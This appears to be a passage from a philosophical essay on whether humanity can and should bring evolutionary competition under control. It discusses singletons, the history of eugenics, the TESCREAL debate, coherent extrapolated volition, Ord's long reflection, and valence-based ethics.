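or about 9%. A singleton that starts out free has the same 5% chance of becoming a tyranny each century, but suppose its tyranny never ends. The chance that it has become one within twenty centuries is then

1 − 0.95^20

or about 64%. Better institutions would help, but only for a time. If they cut the risk to 0.1% per century, it would take about a thousand centuries to reach roughly the same figure. A lasting singleton would have to keep reducing the risk, not just make it small.

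Bostrom's main reply relies on his broad definition of a singleton, which need not be a world government and could be as loose as a shared moral code. A good singleton could also contain many different societies, so that people could compare them and learn from their failures.

This is a good answer to the fear of a vast, meddling bureaucracy, but it is less convincing on permanence. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A shared moral code with that power would have no dictator, but if the code contained a serious mistake, anyone who tried to correct it would be breaking the code. Diversity inside a singleton also lasts only as long as whoever controls the singleton wants it to.

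Bostrom can also reply that a divided world does not protect people from global tyranny. One state might gain a decisive technological lead and impose its rule on everyone else, in which case people would have done better to create a fairer singleton beforehand. Competition is also not always easier to reverse than a singleton. Assadi points out that if technology stops advancing, the practices that are winning at the time may persist indefinitely. Even if such a future were not terrible, he thinks it could count as an existential catastrophe if it fell drastically short of what people might have achieved.

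He still recommends caution about world government and thinks that promoting cooperation among several powers may be more promising. He adds that if competition usually overrides people's decisions, it may also override their decision to stop it.

A treaty on a few dangerous practices is safer than a singleton mainly because its members can leave if it goes wrong. The right to leave also makes the treaty weaker, since the member that gains most from leaving may be the one the others most need to restrain. Stricter penalties for leaving would solve that problem but bring the treaty closer to a singleton. Limited treaties therefore seem the better choice for dangers that people can survive and learn from. The case for an arrangement that is harder to leave is strongest where a single defection could be irreversible, such as the release of a self-replicating AI system that nobody could recall.

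### Whether suffering would end with competition

Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, doubts that bringing competition under control would end suffering, even if people managed it without tyranny. Pain evolved because it teaches animals to avoid harm, and it may be useful for teaching other kinds of mind too. People who no longer had to compete might still train digital minds through something like pain. They might also run detailed simulations of evolution in which vast numbers of creatures suffered as wild animals do now. A person can be in agony even though the body's cells rarely compete as separate organisms would, so cooperation among the parts does not rule out pain in the whole.

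Tomasik would nevertheless feel more hopeful about a future without large-scale competition. Rivals would waste less on conflict, and minds under less pressure might not need to learn as fast, so their makers would have less reason to use pain. He also expects competition to preserve kindness toward those who can return it, but not toward animals or simple digital minds that can suffer, because powerful agents gain nothing by caring about them.

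He accepts that altruists who plan far ahead could compete as hard as anyone and keep some of their power. But he expects them to remain a minority, because selfish people who hoped to live for millions of years would plan just as far ahead. Ending competition would remove the pressure against compassion without making anyone compassionate. A singleton that didn't care about simulated animals could cause more suffering than many rivals who lacked the resources to run the simulations.

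## Who steers, and by which values

If people brought competition under control, they would still have to decide how to use that control. Most writers on the subject say that "we", meaning humanity, should decide.

### Whether humanity can act as one

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain that a group is an agent if it forms goals and beliefs as a group, keeps them reasonably consistent and acts on them, as a well-run company can.

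Voting alone doesn't guarantee it, even if every voter is perfectly rational. Suppose three equal blocs of countries vote on a self-copying program:

| | Is it dangerous? | Should the world ban dangerous programs? | Should the world ban this one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's answers are consistent, but the three majority votes are inconsistent when taken together. Someone has to decide which vote to ignore, and that person largely determines what "humanity" has chosen.

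Humanity has come close to acting as one on narrower matters. Nearly every country helped to eradicate smallpox, because people who agreed on little else agreed that it was bad. Steering humanity's future together would be harder, because people disagree about what their descendants should be like.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares humanity to an adolescent whose power is growing faster than her prudence. The comparison is useful for asking what a wise agent would do in humanity's position. But humanity, unlike an adolescent, has no single mind, so people need a procedure such as voting to determine what they collectively want.

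Those who claim to speak for humanity usually have a weak mandate. The United Nations General Assembly gives each country one vote, so a citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, has roughly 140,000 times as much representation as a citizen of China. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* contrasts this with the Kenyan workers, some paid as little as $1.32 an hour, who sifted through violent and abusive text for the company's training data.

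In 1946, the biologist Julian Huxley, T. H. Huxley's grandson, wrote a pamphlet proposing that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopt a single philosophy, a "scientific world humanism" based on evolution. He became the agency's first head soon afterwards. Delegates objected to the proposal, and UNESCO published the pamphlet as his personal opinion.

### Managers of evolution

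Huxley still held the idea in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957), where he wrote that it was as if man had suddenly become managing director of "the business of evolution", without asking for the job and without being able to refuse it. He reasoned that people already determine which species survive, whether or not they mean to. This is a good reason to pay attention to the effects of what we do, but it doesn't show that anyone should have a director's powers, and even a managing director answers to shareholders who can dismiss him.

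His essay "Transhumanism", in the same book, popularised the word. He hoped that humanity as a whole would transcend itself by realising new possibilities of human nature. The essay is mostly about knowledge, health and surroundings, but Huxley also called for "quality of people, not mere quantity". He was a committed eugenicist who wanted to improve the inherited qualities of the population, and he was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In the 1930s he had suggested that the long-term unemployed should receive relief only if they had no more children.

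In *Out of the Night* (1935), the American geneticist H. J. Muller, who later won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, proposed that women who wished to could conceive with sperm from exceptional men. He thought so many women would be eager that compulsion would be unnecessary, and that within a century or two most people could match the inborn quality of men such as Newton, Beethoven and Lenin.

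The breeder's equation shows what this would take. Assume, generously, that the donors are three standard deviations above average in some trait, that the mothers are average and that heritability is 0.5. The parents' average is then 1.5 standard deviations above the population's, and their children's is expected to be

0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75

standard deviations above it. If every child had such a father, and each generation found new donors as far above its own average, the population would rise by three standard deviations in four generations, or about a century. If one child in ten did, it would take forty generations, or about a thousand years. Muller's schedule therefore required almost everyone to volunteer, which would tempt an impatient government to apply pressure. Few people did volunteer. A sperm bank that the businessman Robert Graham opened in California in 1980, inspired by Muller's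 idea, produced only a little over 200 children before it closed in 1999.

Muller's choice of models also soon became outdated. He had moved to the Soviet Union, and in 1936 he wrote to Stalin to recommend his plan, which Stalin rejected. Muller left the next year, and his later lists of exemplary men dropped Lenin. A programme based on his first list would have produced children chosen by a standard he had since abandoned.

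In 1939 Muller, Julian Huxley and other scientists signed a statement that became known as the Geneticists' Manifesto. They had been asked how to improve the world's population genetically, and they began their answer with social reform. They argued that nobody could compare people's genes fairly while some grew up in poverty and others in comfort. They also rejected the idea that good genes belonged to particular races or classes. They wanted couples to consider the genes of future children only after governments had given people roughly equal opportunities, economic security and access to birth control. Their aims were health, intelligence, and a temperament that favoured fellow feeling over personal success.

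State eugenics was very different in practice. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) recounts that American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963. Most were mentally disabled, but the victims also included deaf, blind and epileptic people, orphans and the homeless. Canada, Sweden, Switzerland and several other countries had their own programmes, with support from progressives as well as racists. The Nazis went on to murder millions of people they considered inferior.

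T. H. Huxley had seen a basic problem with all such plans. In an introduction he added to his lecture in 1894, he doubted that even the keenest judge of character could look at a hundred children and pick out those who would become useful citizens. He suspected that most people who talked of removing the "unfit" had at some time come close to being counted among them. Genetic tests are far better now, but they can't determine which traits are worth having. Julian's brother Aldous gave that decision to ten world controllers in *Brave New World* (1932), a novel that SF Encyclopedia's *Huxley, Julian* treats as part of an argument between the brothers about who should control the future.

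### Whether existential-risk thought inherits eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that eugenics has continued under new names. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their argument. A first wave of eugenics tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. A second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres think seven movements exemplify this second wave. They call them TESCREAL, an acronym that begins with transhumanism and ends with longtermism, the view that influencing the very long-run future is among the most important things people can do.

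Their evidence includes the movements' descent from transhumanism, the many people who belong to more than one of them, a preoccupation with IQ, and discriminatory remarks by leading figures. They also argue that fear of a future catastrophe lets companies present themselves as humanity's protectors while their current products harm people.

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* replies that this is guilt by ancestry, and that the same reasoning would make anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather a eugenicist too. The post adds that effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with the available resources, got its ideas mainly from philosophers who were not eugenicists. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that many of these people share assumptions, such as that the future will soon become very strange, but denies that they share an ideology. Brennan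 compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who have different ideologies but share assumptions that would startle a medieval peasant.

Ancestry can't refute an argument, for the reason T. H. Huxley gave about moral feelings: where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is right. But a programme's history can show how plans of its kind go wrong. That evidence bears on a present proposal to the extent that the proposal has the features that did the damage, which vary a good deal:

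| Proposal | Means | Who decides | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sterilisation laws | Forced surgery | Officials and doctors | Fewer children of "unfit" parents |
| Muller's plan | Donated sperm | Women, choosing among selected donors | More people with exceptional abilities |
| Geneticists' Manifesto | Social equality, then birth control and donated sperm | Informed couples | Health, intelligence and fellow feeling |
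| Bostrom's levy | Taxes and subsidies | A singleton | A future that contains conscious, worthwhile lives |

Unlike eugenics, Bostrom's tax would not interfere with anyone's body, and it would protect good lives instead of removing supposedly bad ones. But officials would still decide which kinds of mind should multiply, and they might wrongly classify a conscious mind as mindless. That risk makes the history of eugenics relevant to the tax. The same history is a much weaker objection to a treaty against releasing self-replicating programs, because such a treaty doesn't rank anyone.

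Critics also object to who defines the goal, whatever the idea's intellectual ancestry. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, so using the concept requires a view of what humanity should become. A Truthdig article objects that Bostrom once described the goal as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible, and that writers in this tradition rarely ask what Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want instead. In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) makes a related argument from political theory, that the field neglects history and turns the future into a problem of technological optimisation. Some longtermists concede part of this. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* calls it farcical to equate transhumanism with eugenics but accepts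 that some proposed routes to safety could worsen inequality.

The objection weakens the part of the concept about lost potential much more than the part about extinction, because people with very different ideals can all object to everyone dying.

### Judging selection by values that selection produced

Even a perfectly representative "we" would have to decide whether to trust its own values. People want to steer because selection operates without regard to what matters, but selection on genes and culture also produced their ideas about what matters. If they distrust selection, it seems that they should distrust those ideas too. Anyone who trusts the ideas may wonder why selection shouldn't be left to produce more.

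The second half of this dilemma is easy to answer, because we can judge two results of selection differently. Someone can be glad that selection produced affection between parents and children without expecting selection to preserve affection among minds that copy themselves.

The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that if moral truths existed independently of what anyone thought, it would be a remarkable coincidence if natural selection had led us to them, since it favored only what helped our ancestors reproduce. She concluded that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. If she is right, people don't need to check their values against anything outside themselves. But different people start from different attitudes, so humanity may have no single set of values to steer by.

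### Keeping what survives reflection

One answer is that humanity should revise its values the way Stanovich thinks each person should, a few at a time, judging them by the rest. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for a very powerful AI, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those improved wishes agreed.

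Reflection has changed values before. Many people who defended slavery already believed that it was wrong to treat others as they would hate to be treated, and abolitionists pressed them on the contradiction. Such arguments helped people to be guided more by their evolved capacity for sympathy and less by their evolved preference for their own group.

But reflection may not lead everyone to the same conclusions. Suppose two people each believe that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a minor pleasure, that farming animals often does so, and that buying the meat is fine. When they notice the conflict, one gives up meat and the other decides that animal suffering matters less than she had thought. Both are now consistent, but they disagree more than before. Yudkowsky's AI would have no agreement to act on here. Someone would also have to choose whose wishes it started from, and leaving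 out animals or future people could change the result.

This answer therefore supports settling only what people from very different traditions come to agree on. At present, they probably agree only on a short list of things to prevent, and not on what our descendants should be like.

### Putting off what nobody can undo

Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level, then spend as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best. During this period, which he calls the *long reflection*, people would go on with their lives and would only have to put off choices that irreversibly committed everyone.

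The philosopher William MacAskill has also defended the idea. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he explains that it is meant to prevent *value lock-in*, in which one set of values becomes dominant and stays dominant for an extremely long time. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1700. If some power had been able to fix its values permanently then, slavery might never have been abolished, and we have no reason to think that ours is the first generation without a comparable blind spot. Bostrom similarly argues, in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) reprinted in *“Letter from Utopia” and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*, that it is very valuable to keep someone able to intervene if the future starts to go badly.

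How long it pays to wait depends on how dangerous waiting is. Suppose that humanity must choose between two futures, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing. Choosing now, people would have a 50% chance of being right, so the choice is worth 50. After enough reflection they would have a 90% chance. But in every century of waiting there is a probability *h* that a disaster or a rival takes the choice away from them, leaving nothing of value. Waiting *t* centuries is better if

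0.9 × (1 − *h*)^*t* × 100 > 50

If *h* is 1%, they should wait no longer than about 58 centuries. If it is one in six, Ord's estimate of the existential risk over the next hundred years, they should wait no longer than about three. This is why he puts safety before reflection. It also means the long reflection can't help with decisions people must make while the danger is still high.

Robin Hanson criticized the proposal in 2021, arguing that stopping everyone from taking irreversible steps would require something close to a world government, which could itself prove irreversible. The pause would carry the political dangers of any singleton, and whoever ran it would also decide when people had reflected enough. Selection would continue during the pause. Over enough centuries, a faction that cared nothing for reflection could outgrow the rest, and the people who finally chose might not share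 the concerns of those who had decided to wait.

These objections are much weaker against a ban on only a few irreversible acts, such as releasing self-replicating AI, because later generations could lift the ban. Anyone who wants a broader pause has to show that the authority enforcing it would be easier to dismantle than the postponed choices would be to reverse.

### Conscious experience as the standard

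The remaining answer tries to find something that selection did not make valuable. In *The Universal Plot*, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson (2017) sees the central conflict in ethics as between consciousness and *pure replicators*. When he applies the term to minds, he means an intelligence that puts everything it has into surviving and reproducing, and doesn't care how good or bad any experience feels, including its own. He thinks our genes are presumably pure replicators too, but we are not, because we care about how lives feel.

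This offers a way out of the circle. Selection made sugar taste pleasant and kidney stones hurt, but it arguably did not make agony bad. Anyone who has had a kidney stone can tell that agony is bad from the experience itself. *Thoughts on the ‘Is-Ought Problem’ from a Qualia Realist Point of View* therefore recommends looking at such extremes.

Gómez-Emilsson states the conflict in terms of how an intelligence chooses the systems that work for it, which might be brains or computers. Each system has an efficiency, *e*, and a *valence*, *v*, which is how good or bad it feels to be that system. An altruistic intelligence considers both, while a pure replicator looks only at *e*. In an invented example, one system has an efficiency of 10 and a valence of −5, and another has an efficiency of 9 and a valence of +5. A pure replicator picks the first. An altruist who scores systems by

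*e* + 0.2 × *v*

gives the first 9 and the second 10, and so picks the second. She gives up a tenth of her efficiency, and in open competition that cost would eventually remove her. Without an early singleton, Gómez-Emilsson expects pure replicators to win by default.

Even then, the outcome would depend on which feelings turned out to be useful. Pure replicators would fill the universe with bliss as a by-product if pleasant states were the most useful, and with suffering if painful ones were. Bostrom considers the same question for uploads whose owners could adjust the uploads' moods to maximise profit. He sees no compelling reason to expect that the best workers would be joyfully eager rather than anxious and sullen. People's usual cheerfulness may have evolved to show others that they were doing well, and an owner would have no need for uploads to send that signal.

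A serious weakness of this standard as a guide to steering is that nobody can measure valence. Gómez-Emilsson believes that valence is a mathematical property of an experience, but admits that it is highly controversial whether anyone could compute it, or even whether it is objective. Theories of consciousness differ on which systems feel anything, and a civilisation that adopted the wrong one might convert whole planets into machines for producing bliss that no one felt. Many people would also reject the goal itself. Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. He expected them to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and know people as well as feel as if they do. Gómez-Emilsson would say that they are mistaking the cause of a good feeling for the source of its value, but that is the point in dispute.

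Of the three answers, this one would settle the most now and rests on the least secure evidence. A weaker version requires only that people agree agony is bad and want the future to contain someone who is conscious. They can do so without believing that only feelings matter or having a theory of consciousness. That would be enough to oppose creating enormous numbers of minds that might suffer, or irrevocably handing the world over to systems that might feel nothing. Later generations could still decide what else is worth having.
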